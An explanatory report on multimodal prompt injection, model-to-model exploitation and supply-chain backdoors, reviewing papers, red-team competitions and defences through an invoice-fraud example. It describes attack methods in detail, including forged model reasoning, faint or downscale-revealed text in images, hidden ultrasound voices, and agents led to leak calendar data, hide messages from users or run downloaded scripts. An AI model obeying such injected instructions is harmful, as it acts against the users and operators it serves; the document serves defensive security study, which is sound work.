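# Multimodal injection, model-to-model exploitation and supply-chain compromise: forecasts of future attacks on language-model systems

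## What are the three threats, and what do they have in common?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a sequence. It repeats this prediction to produce an answer, a summary or a command for another program. Companies have built these models into products that read e-mail, search the web, write code and move money. Many of these products are AI agents, in which the model takes many steps using tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line.

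Anyone who can get words into a language model's input has some chance of steering it. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in the input to make the model do something its operator or user did not authorise. Early attackers typed those instructions, but security researchers expect later ones to use routes that draw less scrutiny. In multimodal injection, an image, a sound, a video or a screenshot carries the instructions. In model-to-model exploitation, one model's output makes another model misbehave. Supply-chain compromise works through components a system's builder got from others, such as training data, software packages, tools, or the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves.

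### One sequence of tokens

Before a model responds, the software around it joins several texts into one input. The developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) usually come first, then the user's request, then any material the task requires, such as a web page, a contract or the result of a database lookup. Special tokens called role tags mark where each part starts. Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user's request and to treat a web page as information rather than instructions. But this priority comes only from training, and no separate mechanism stops a sentence in the web page from having the same effect as one in the system prompt.

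Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, and engineers fixed it. A website that looks up customers by name might paste whatever the visitor typed into a command in SQL, the language of databases. A visitor who typed a piece of SQL instead of a name could then read or change the whole database. The fix was the parameterised query, in which the developer sends a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database parses the command before it fills the gap, so nothing the visitor types can become part of the command. A prompt has no such gap, because natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from information. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a table of such failures since the 1990s, which lists parameterised queries as the fix for SQL injection and marks prompt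 injection as "open". In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads web developers to expect a fix that may never come.

A language model converts every token into a vector, a list of numbers, and places instructions and data in the same space of vectors. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that a model of this design cannot prevent prompt injection perfectly without some enforced separation between instructions and data. The proof does not establish how often attacks succeed in practice.

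Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how role tags affect models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different tags and trained simple classifiers to tell from that activity which tag surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same each time, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. The researchers then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening that included the model's own written reasoning. The reasoning scored 85% on the measure for "own reasoning" with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user text, so the score depended on the style of the passage and hardly at all on its label.

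The same team turned this into an attack by forging reasoning in the model's own style. They asked an agent to summarise a web page that hid a fake user command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone worked in 0–2% of attempts on every model but one, where it worked in 26%. With forged reasoning attached, it worked in 56–70% of attempts across the models. In a separate test on harmful requests, rewording the forgeries to remove the style but keep the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. The percentages describe models from 2025. The finding about style is more durable, and it explains why markers around outside text help only somewhat. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such markers, and written warnings to the model, as useful but not a hard security boundary.

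For some jobs, a developer can simply tell the model to ignore every instruction it finds in outside material. But Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* that real agents often have to act on what they find, for example when a configuration file specifies how to proceed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that even if an agent follows only the user's instructions, false data can still end up in the arguments of a tool call.

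### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection the attacker types into the system, while in indirect prompt injection the attacker plants text in something the model will read while working and needs no access to the system. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, where invisible text on a web page could take control of the assistant reading that page. The paper's list of delivery routes already included e-mails, code repositories, text that a user unknowingly copies and pastes, and prompts hidden in images. In David C's example, a job candidate hides an instruction in a CV to make the recruiter's model approve it for interview.

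A model can follow instructions in its input even when no attacker put them there. Willison (2025), the developer who named the attack in 2022, describes a chatbot that answered questions from his software's documentation in *Prompt injection*, a collection of his posts. When asked for the meaning of life, the chatbot replied in the character of a witty gerbil. The search step had pasted part of the release notes into its input, including a sample prompt that told a model to pretend to be one.

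Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though the two often go by the same name. A jailbreaker tries to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a drug. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) describe a jailbreak as a user working against the model's designer, and a prompt injection as a third party working against the user. Willison counts an attack as injection only if the application joins trusted and untrusted text. These definitions disagree about a customer who tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its instructions. The first excludes this case because no third party is involved, while Willison's makes it (direct) injection because the shop's prompt and the customer's text are joined in one input. The label matters less here than Willison's point that the harm from an injection depends on what the application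 can do. A translation app may start talking like a pirate, whereas an assistant with access to a mailbox may forward the owner's password-reset messages to a stranger.

### The three threats in one system

A hypothetical company pays its suppliers with the help of two agents. Invoices arrive by e-mail as scanned images. An assistant reads each scan, extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the bank account, and sends them in a short message to a payments agent. The payments agent checks the amount against the order and makes the transfer. Both agents run on a model that the company downloaded from a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face, and both use tools from outside vendors, including one that converts currencies. A clerk looks over the list of payments on Fridays.

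A fraudster who hides instructions in an invoice image is using multimodal injection, which in this case is also indirect injection. A line of text too faint for the clerk to notice says that the supplier has changed banks and that the assistant should use the new account and mark it as verified. The assistant's model receives the image in the same sequence as its system prompt, so the missing boundary between instructions and data affects images as much as text.

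If the assistant complies, the payments agent gets a message with the wrong account number and a note that someone has verified it. The agent never received the scan, and the message comes in the usual format from the component that always sends it messages, so it pays. This second step is model-to-model exploitation. Here the assistant only passes the attack on, but a model can also devise one. Security engineers have long called a component in the payments agent's position a confused deputy, because it holds a privilege and someone without that privilege gets it to act on their behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning that designers can limit the damage but cannot remove the confusion.

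The supply-chain attacker may never send an invoice, because the attack can be hidden in components the company installed itself, perhaps months earlier. Whoever published the downloaded model could have given it a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a certain supplier's name. The chat template, a small program shipped with the model that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads, could add a sentence to that text. The currency tool could do something besides convert currencies.

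An old form of fraud also works here, which is to print the wrong account number on an otherwise correct invoice. The invoice contains no instruction, so even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still pay it. A clerk who phoned the supplier to check the account number would catch the fraud.

In the first three cases, the system trusts a channel that nobody inspects as closely as the text a user types. Greshake and colleagues observed in 2023 that some products filtered what users typed but not the material they retrieved. The agents' internal messages and the model file get even less scrutiny. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in research, where most studies treat training data and retrieval databases as trusted, although attacks on both exist.

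The threats differ mainly in timing. The faint line and the false message act while the system runs, and the company can find them in that day's records if it keeps any. A backdoored model was compromised before the first invoice came in, along with every other system running the same file, and the remedy is to replace the model. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses the stage of a system's life cycle as one of the main ways of sorting attacks. Tools are harder to classify this way, since a publisher can change a tool after the customer has approved it. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) puts manipulated inputs, compromised models and the protocols between agents into a single threat model. This makes sense for a system like this one, where a fraudster needs only one kind of attack to succeed.

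### Static and adaptive attacks

A static test runs a fixed set of known attack texts against a defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker tries a text against a particular defence, scores the result, keeps what came closest, changes it and tries again. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences this way, using automated search, reinforcement learning, gradient methods and a competition with more than 500 human participants. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

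Two of the defences show how a low attack success rate can mislead. Spotlighting marks off text with delimiters so that the model gives more weight to the trusted part. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. On a benchmark of agent tasks, static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search for attacks raised the success rate above 95% against both. One text that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the malicious task as a step the assistant had to complete before it could fulfil the user's request. Repeating the request doesn't help against that attack, and may even make the step seem more urgent.

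These are worst-case figures, because the researchers gave their attackers ample computing power and tested whether a defence could fail, without considering the resources needed to break it. The static test is a closer match for a fraudster who mails the same doctored scan to a thousand companies. The adaptive figure is a better guide when the fraudster knows which public model a company downloaded, and so can get the same file and practise on it until an attack works. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed used automated optimisation, while most evaluations of defences still relied on hand-written templates.

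### Reading a success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker's goal is reached. Attempts and scenarios are very different units. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined jailbreak studies and found that the rates usually count goals met, with some number of tries allowed per goal. If one try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

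1 − (1 − p)^K

If a single try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 tries and 98% after 392. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival, but their method picked the best of 392 responses to each request, while the rival got only one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each, with no jailbreak but with the randomness turned up. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests, which is higher than many published jailbreaks had scored on Llama 2.

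The judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked, can also make one system look safer than another when it isn't. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems. If the judge catches 90% of real successes on the first system and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, it will report a 60% success rate. If it catches 76% of successes on the second system and wrongly counts 16% of failures, it will report 46%. The judge is 80% accurate overall in both cases, yet the second system looks safer although both are equally vulnerable.

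Ferrag and colleagues print a table that lists success rates of at least 50% for adaptive indirect injection, 100% for a backdoor and 90% for poisoning the documents a model retrieves. These figures don't rank the threats, because the studies behind them start from different points. A backdoor study normally starts from a model the researchers have already altered and tests whether the trigger works, so its percentage leaves out the hard part for a real attacker, which is getting a victim to install that model. An injection study starts from a model the attacker has not touched. Even Nasr and colleagues, who ran all their attacks themselves, warn that their figures are not necessarily comparable across defences, because they kept each defence's original test. Comparisons within one experiment are more reliable. Ye and colleagues, for example, changed the wording of their forgeries and saw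 success fall from 61% to 10%.

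## Why do forecasters expect attackers to move to these channels?

Greshake and colleagues made an early version of this forecast in 2023, in the paper that introduced indirect prompt injection. They could not access the version of GPT-4 that could read images, so they tested smaller models built to imitate it and had some success steering one with a picture. They wrote that similar attacks "should be expected when implementing any additional modalities" (types of input, such as sound or video). For systems with several agents, they proposed studying injections that spread from one agent to the next and attacks that deceive a supervising agent. They also built a small example of an injection that spreads, in which a mock e-mail assistant read a malicious message, looked through its owner's address book and forwarded the message. Any assistant reading the recipients' mail would then take in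 the same instructions.

Their tests on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, came close to a supply-chain attack. An instruction in a software package's code comment could change what Copilot suggested to anyone who opened the package, though it worked much less well in larger programs.

In late 2024, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of the main security risks in software, included attacks through images in its 2025 list for language-model applications. *Advanced Prompt Injection Techniques* (2024) reproduces a scenario from the list in which an attacker hides a prompt in an image that accompanies harmless text. When the model processes the two together, it may take an unauthorised action or disclose sensitive information.

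A separate OWASP list for AI agents followed in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced its ten entries, two of which match threats in this report. Microsoft summarises ASI04, the supply-chain entry, as compromised third-party agents, tools, plugins, registries or update channels. ASI07 covers messages between agents that someone has forged, intercepted or altered.

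The launch post presents all ten risks as having already happened ("These are not theoretical risks"), but it gives named examples for only six. One of these is ASI04, for which it cites an exploit of the connector that links agents to GitHub. ASI07 has no named example, although Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that forged messages "misdirected entire clusters" of agents.

People give four arguments for expecting attackers to move to these channels: new inputs add entry points, defences on text push attackers elsewhere, messages from colleagues and suppliers are trusted more than a stranger's text, and one compromised supplier reaches many victims. Any of these could be right even if the others are wrong. The claim that attackers will move is stronger than the claim that an attack is possible, which one working demonstration can confirm. Neither Greshake and colleagues nor the OWASP post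 gives a date or probability for a change in attackers' behaviour.

### More inputs, more entry points

Each new kind of input a product accepts gives attackers another way in if outsiders can supply that input and its content can steer the model. Both conditions often hold. Anyone can send a company a scanned invoice, and Greshake and colleagues had already steered a small model with a picture.

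Newer designs may also weaken existing defences. NVIDIA describes models that handle sound and images directly in their main reasoning layers, without first converting them to text. Its researchers looked for attacks that contain no hidden text, which a filter that searches for suspicious sentences would miss.

This argument is sound, but it shows only that attackers have more options. Whether they use these options depends partly on the product. An agent that works from screenshots has no plain-text channel for an outsider to attack, so the attacker uses the screen regardless of how well other systems handle text. If a system reads both web pages and images, the attacker can choose between them.

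### The attacker's choice

A simple formula for the expected profit from an attack is

profit = p × N × v − c

where p is the probability that the attack succeeds against one victim, N is the number of victims it reaches, v is the value of each success to the attacker, and c is the cost of preparing and delivering the attack.

Suppose an attacker can either plant instructions on web pages that agents read or publish a poisoned software package. All the numbers in this table are invented.

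| Route | p | N | v | c | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on web pages | 0.1% | 10,000 | $50 | $100 | $400 |
| Poisoned package | 5% | 2,000 | $50 | $3,000 | $2,000 |
| Text that succeeds ten times as often | 1% | 10,000 | $50 | $100 | $4,900 |

If text attacks succeed 0.1% of the time, the package earns five times as much as they do, even though it costs thirty times as much and reaches a fifth of the victims. At a 1% success rate, text attacks earn more, and the two routes earn the same at 0.42%. So the second argument, that a hardened text channel pushes attackers elsewhere, holds only if text is hard to attack.

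It also assumes that attackers have to choose. In the first two rows both routes are profitable, and an attacker with enough time would use both. Better text defences would then reduce the income from text attacks without causing any new attacks on packages. Attackers switch from one route to the other only when their time, money or skill is limited and the best use of it changes. They could also switch because poisoning packages became cheaper, even if text defences did not improve.

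### How hard is text to attack?

The evidence from 2025 gives the second argument little support. According to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that technical safeguards were improving but that attackers could still get around them, for instance with prompt injection. The security company Aikido points to a chart in the same report showing that attack success rates fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025 but stayed relatively high. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the success rate at about 50% for an attacker who gets ten attempts.

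A three-week public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI provides much finer detail. AI developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped, as did the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how 464 participants competed for $40,000 by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an agent was partway through an ordinary task, such as checking a mailbox for urgent messages, and the participant wrote part of something it was about to read, such as a marketing e-mail. A typical goal was to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give the user no hint that anything had gone wrong. A program checked the agent's action, and a language model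 judged its answer.

Attacks succeeded against every model. Participants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding four pilot scenarios, they found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. More capable models were not reliably safer. Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored around 85% on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's resistance to attack depends more on how it was trained than on its general ability.

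They call their rates an upper bound on what an attacker could do in a single turn, because participants saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers would have to guess most of this. The organisers also asked for the filters that some companies put around their models to be turned off.

In another respect, the rates make text look harder to attack than it is, because they count every draft a participant tried. When the researchers reran attacks that had already beaten a Claude or GPT model, at least half succeeded again on the same model. The 0.5% for Opus 4.5 therefore mostly reflects the work of finding an attack, which takes about 200 drafts per success. That work belongs under c, the cost, in the formula. The p for a finished attack is closer to 50% in the scenario it was written for, and the attacker can send the same text to any number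 of victims who run a similar agent.

Some attacks also worked on models they were not written for. The 44 texts in the researchers' collection that had beaten Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Texts that had beaten other models rarely worked on Opus 4.5, and none of those that had beaten the much weaker Qwen3 VL did. One participant used a template to tell the agent it was inside a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes, the template worked against nine models across 21 scenarios.

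Text attacks have become much harder since then, at least on some models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks reused from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes commonly used robustness tests as saturated, meaning that the company's latest models do so well that the tests no longer reveal much.

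*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes July 2026 figures for a benchmark based on Gray Swan's competition. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. With 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against Sol. If the attempts were independent, 15 of them would have succeeded against Sol about 38% of the time. The observed 20.0% suggests that attacks succeed much more easily in some scenarios than in others.

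The differences between models matter more for the second argument than their general improvement. At the two single-attempt rates, an attacker in the invented example would earn $900 using text against agents that run on Opus 5 and $15,400 against agents that run on Sol. The poisoned package would earn $2,000 in both cases, so the attacker would have a reason to change channels only against the agents that run on Opus 5. In Schneier's figures, 43.9% of attackers succeeded within 15 attempts against Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model listed.

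Even the lowest figures need caution because static tests reuse old attacks. Kurakin and colleagues used a swarm of AI agents to write new attacks, which got through to models that had resisted the reused ones. Commenting in June on an experiment in which 6,000 attempts had failed, Willison (2026) agreed that training had made injection much harder. He still advised against any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

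Better defenses on text channels push attackers towards images and screens only if those are easier to attack, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents that used tools through text and 3.13% of the time against agents that worked from screenshots. These averages are hard to compare because three of the models could not read images and did not take part in the screen scenarios. Two individual models were more vulnerable on screens than with text tools, with attack success rates of 16.2% versus 8.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% versus 0.6% for Opus 4.5.

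The gap was wider in figures that VentureBeat reported in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. Attacks never succeeded in a coding test, but a single attempt through a screen interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. That fits the forecast well, since attackers had a better chance through the screen than through text. But on Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, a single attempt through a screen succeeded only 0.43% of the time. For Opus 5, The Decoder reports no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 test scenarios. Developers can apparently harden another channel within months, so an attacker who moved to screens in February would have had to move again by summer, at least against customers who kept their models up to date.

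### Do agents trust their colleagues more?

The third argument is that a message from another agent, or from a supplier's tool, gets more trust than a stranger's web page. This could mean that the software around the model checks such messages less carefully, or that the model itself is more willing to obey them. The argument does not depend on how hard text is to attack.

These channels have weaker checks because of how systems are designed. In 2023, Bing Chat screened what users typed but not the web pages it read, and the payments agent in the invoice example accepts the account number from the assistant without verifying it. Any system that inspects external input but not the data passed between its own components has this weakness.

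Testing whether models are more obedient towards colleagues would take a controlled comparison, in which researchers give an agent the same instruction from a stranger and from a colleague and change nothing else. The OWASP launch post does not include one. The role-tag experiments by Ye et al. give some reason for doubt, because the label on a passage had almost no effect on how a model registered it, while its style had a large effect. If sender names work in a similar way, an agent would be swayed by any message that sounds like a colleague's, even one written by a stranger.

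OpenAI's own tests also provide some evidence against the idea that models obey sources in order of trust. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks through chat, but failed more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content, which should carry less authority than the user. The comparison is only suggestive because the two kinds of test differ in other ways too.

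The third argument is strongest as a claim about missing checks. Microsoft's summary of ASI07 attributes the problem to weak authentication (proof of who sent a message) and weak integrity checks (which show whether anyone has altered it). Better versions of both would stop an outsider from forging a message to the payments agent, but they wouldn't help if a doctored scan had fooled the assistant, because the assistant really did send the message and nobody changed it on the way.

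### One supplier, many victims

The fourth argument is that N, the number of victims, can be large because thousands of companies may install the same package or download the same model. A single compromise can reach all of them. Sotiropoulos and colleagues are especially concerned about components that agents load while running, through protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other. Even if a company checks everything it installs, its agents could still load a poisoned tool later.

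Such an attack can also be cheap to prepare. Help Net Security describes a cost imbalance in training data, where an attacker needs to add only a few hundred malicious documents. But even with a low c and a high N in the formula, the attack pays off only if the poisoned component stays in use until it does its damage, and a widely used component has more people who might notice something wrong. If someone spots the package in the invented example after 200 installations and the registry removes it, the attacker earns $500 after spending $3,000, a loss of $2,500.

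Each success may also be worth less, because someone who poisons a popular package doesn't know what most of the systems that install it do or can access. The fraudster with the doctored invoice, by contrast, knows that the assistant reading it helps to make payments. A supply-chain attacker can get around this by choosing, for example, a component that only banks use, but then loses much of the reach that made the attack attractive.

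Malicious text can also reach many victims. Thousands of agents may read a single web page, and the simulation template from the Gray Swan competition worked on nine models. Supply-chain compromise therefore has a smaller advantage over text attacks than a comparison with one malicious e-mail would suggest. The advantage is largest when the compromised component has its own access to files or accounts, because the attack may then succeed without manipulating a model.

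### The case for staying with text

Sceptics doubt that attackers will use these channels while easier and cheaper attacks still work. Greshake and colleagues gave a similar reason in 2023, when they compared prompt injection with older attacks on machine learning, such as backdoors. Injection took less skill and money and required almost no knowledge of the model. Many of their attack texts worked on the first try, and they left in the spelling mistakes to show how little editing the texts needed.

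The first draft of a text attack is unlikely to work on the best models of 2026, but the Gray Swan competition gives a rough idea of how little such attacks cost on earlier models. Its organisers offered $40,000 in prizes and received 8,648 successful attacks, which is less than $5 in prize money for each. The participants' time was surely worth more than that, and some of them may have competed for fun. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan relaunched the contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes.

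The sceptics can also argue that even if text has become harder to attack, attackers can change victims instead of channels. Kurakin and colleagues found remarkably low resistance to injection in several capable models with public weights, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. A criminal whose web-page text stops working on Claude may do better to look for companies that run one of those models than to learn how to poison a package. Criminals can also still use the old fraud of printing a false account number on an invoice.

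This reply works best for attackers who don't care whom they rob, and less well for a spy who wants one ministry's documents or a thief who knows that a particular company is about to make a large transfer. Neither can switch to an easier victim, and a high v justifies a high c. If the target's model resists text attacks, such an attacker has good reason to try going through its suppliers, its other agents or the images it accepts. The forecasts are therefore more plausible for targeted attacks than for mass fraud, where they hold only if nearly every model in common use becomes hard to attack through text.

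## How can an image, a sound or a screen carry instructions into a model?

Before a language model can use an image or a recording, software must convert it into vectors that join the rest of the input. An attacker can put obvious words in the image or recording, or words that people overlook. With access to the model's weights, an attacker can also compute small changes that steer the model without words. An ordinary-looking pop-up can mislead an agent that works from a screen.

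### From pixels and sound to vectors

Software cuts an image into small squares called patches, and a neural network turns the patches into vectors. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, describe how a web agent's model then combines them. It gives each patch a score s for its relevance to the text it is processing, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

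If 100 patches have the same score, each has a weight of 1%. If the score of one patch then rises by 5, its weight jumps to 60% and the other 99 share the remaining 40%. A real model repeats this calculation many times in many layers, so no single score determines the outcome. But the arithmetic shows how an advertiser who controls one small square of a page might draw the model's attention away from the rest.

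*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the older design for handling speech, in which one program transcribed a recording and a language model read the transcript. Newer models process the sound directly. In some, an encoder turns each short slice of sound into a vector, and the software replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list called a codebook. The entry's number then works like a word in the model's vocabulary. Most of the models tested in the paper skip the codebook and use a small network to map the sound's vector into the space of word vectors.

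The older design produced a transcript that a filter could inspect, but a newer model may never produce one. In a voice chat, one recording can contain both the user's request and the material it refers to, with no obvious place for a role tag to separate them.

### Readable words in a picture

The simplest attack is to write the instruction on the image. In *Image-based Prompt Injection*, Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote instructions across photographs in neon purple letters, telling the model to output a fixed string instead of describing the picture. They sent the photographs to GPT-4-turbo, an older OpenAI model, and the attack worked 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the wording. But they sent each photograph without a user request, so the instructions didn't have to override one.

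*Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on models that already had a task, as working assistants usually do. It gave them 100 document images, each with an ordinary question about the document, and a tool they were to use only if the user's request explicitly required it. An attack succeeded only if the model called the tool with exactly the arguments the attacker had chosen. Plain-language instructions written on the image succeeded in none of the 100 scenarios on Claude Opus 4.7, in 9% on GPT-5.5 and in 18% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rates may be low because models treat words in a picture as part of the document and give the typed request priority.

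Repeat-After-Me avoids this problem by replacing the task description in the image with an instruction to begin the reply with a particular string, which is the tool call. The model can follow this instruction and still answer the user's question. This change alone raised the average success rate across six models from 8.7% to 31.7%.

The researchers then had a second model rewrite the text, using the victim model's responses as feedback, for up to 50 rounds of 32 versions each. That brought the success rate to 47% on both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and to 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. In another test, the system prompt contained private facts about a user and an instruction not to reveal them. The attacker didn't know the facts, so the image supplied only the opening of a reply for the model to complete. The attack worked in at least 90% of scenarios on all three models.

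These rates are for an attacker who can query the same model up to 1,600 times per scenario. With less access, the attack still worked, but less often: images prepared against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 20% of scenarios on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The results also may not carry over fully to agents that fetch their own images. Chen, Tsai and colleagues placed each image in the user's turn, and they expect the attack to be weaker when an image arrives as a tool result, which has less authority.

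The same team found an attack that worked much more often when an image was added to the text. They simulated OpenClaw, an open-source agent, connected to a Discord channel and protected by its usual warnings about untrusted messages. The attacker was an ordinary member of the channel who wanted the agent to overwrite one of its own settings files, which it loads into its system prompt at every start. Text messages alone never achieved this against GPT-5.5, even after 1,600 steps of revision, and achieved it in 32% of scenarios against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Combining a text message with an optimised image succeeded in 90% of scenarios against GPT-5.5 and 100% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers then used one image and one message to make a real OpenClaw agent download and run a script.

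This result supports the forecast that attackers will turn to images as attacks through text get harder. It comes from one agent and two models, but it compares the channels on the same task, which was not possible with the averages from the Gray Swan competition.

Simple defences helped some models more than others. Halving the image's resolution and then restoring it, which blurs the writing, cut the attack's success rate from 47% to 4% on GPT-5.5 but only from 85% to 57% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The most consistent defence extracted the image's text separately and gave it to the model between two warnings that the text was untrusted, which left success rates of 5% to 21%. These were static tests, because the attacker had prepared all the images without knowing about the defences. Prompt Sandwiching also did well in static tests before it was tested against an adaptive attack.

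### Words that people overlook

A person would notice neon letters in an image or a strange sentence at the top of a document. An attacker who expects a person to look can make the words smaller or fainter, but the model may then miss them too. When Nagaraja and colleagues shrank their purple text, the success rate fell from 38% at the largest size in that test to zero at the smallest. Matching each letter to the background behind it succeeded 25% of the time at best. Their most effective disguise, a single colour for the whole text close to the average of the surrounding area, succeeded 64% of the time.

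Newer models differ greatly in how they handle faint text. When Chen, Tsai and colleagues lowered the contrast of their injected line until it nearly matched the page, the success rate dropped from 47% to zero on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Very small text produced a similar split. In the invoice example, a line too faint for the clerk to see would be a serious threat if the assistant ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro but a minor one on either of the others.

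*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites work on cancer medicine in which Clusmann and colleagues (2025) embedded small or low-contrast instructions in medical images. This is worrying because a doctor and a model may both rely on the same scan.

**Text that appears when an image shrinks.** In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated images containing instructions that become legible only after software shrinks the image. Many products shrink large uploads before passing them to a model. The simplest method keeps one pixel from each block, so reducing an image to a quarter of its width and height keeps one pixel in 16. An attacker who knows which pixels are kept can use them to draw a second picture, which looks like scattered specks at full size.

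Better methods blend neighbouring pixels using a fixed formula, which an attacker can work backwards from. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) explains that bicubic interpolation, a common method, computes each new pixel from 16 old ones and gives some of them much more weight than others. The researchers chose pictures with large dark areas and adjusted the pixels there so that shrinking the image turned the dark background red and made black letters stand out against it. Products use different methods, so the researchers first uploaded test patterns such as checkerboards to work out which one each product used.

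The attack worked on several Google products, including the Gemini web interface and Google Assistant on an Android phone, and on Genspark, another company's AI agent. In Google's command-line tool, an innocent-looking image made the model e-mail the user's calendar data to the attacker. The hidden text succeeded partly because the calendar connector, by default, approved every tool call without asking the user.

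A product can counter this attack by refusing oversized images instead of shrinking them, or by showing the user exactly the version the model will receive. Trail of Bits recommends both, but considers it more important to require the user's confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. An abstract for a later talk, Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), extends the idea behind the attack to audio and other material that software transforms before a model receives it.

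An attacker can hide a spoken instruction behind the user's own voice. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, mixed a second, disguised voice into recordings of a user's request and played the result to 11 models that could call tools in a test environment. They tried ten disguises, including ultrasound, a foreign language, whispering and speech distorted to resemble background noise. The hidden voice often began by suggesting that the task had changed.

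Averaged over the ten disguises, Gemini 3 Pro followed the hidden instruction in 69.1% of samples, the highest rate of the 11 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 27.0%, but it carried out only 42% of users' requests even with no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. A model that can't recognize its user's speech is unlikely to recognize the attacker's, so models may become more exposed to this attack as they get better at recognizing speech.

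The disguise affected success even more than the model did. Instructions carried on ultrasound succeeded in 81.6% of samples on average, those in foreign speech in 72.4%, and whispered ones in only 5.8%. Liu and colleagues produced these figures by combining sound files. When they played attacks through the air, ultrasound weakened noticeably with distance, while foreign speech held up better. An attacker in a café might therefore do best with an audible sentence in a language the victim doesn't understand.

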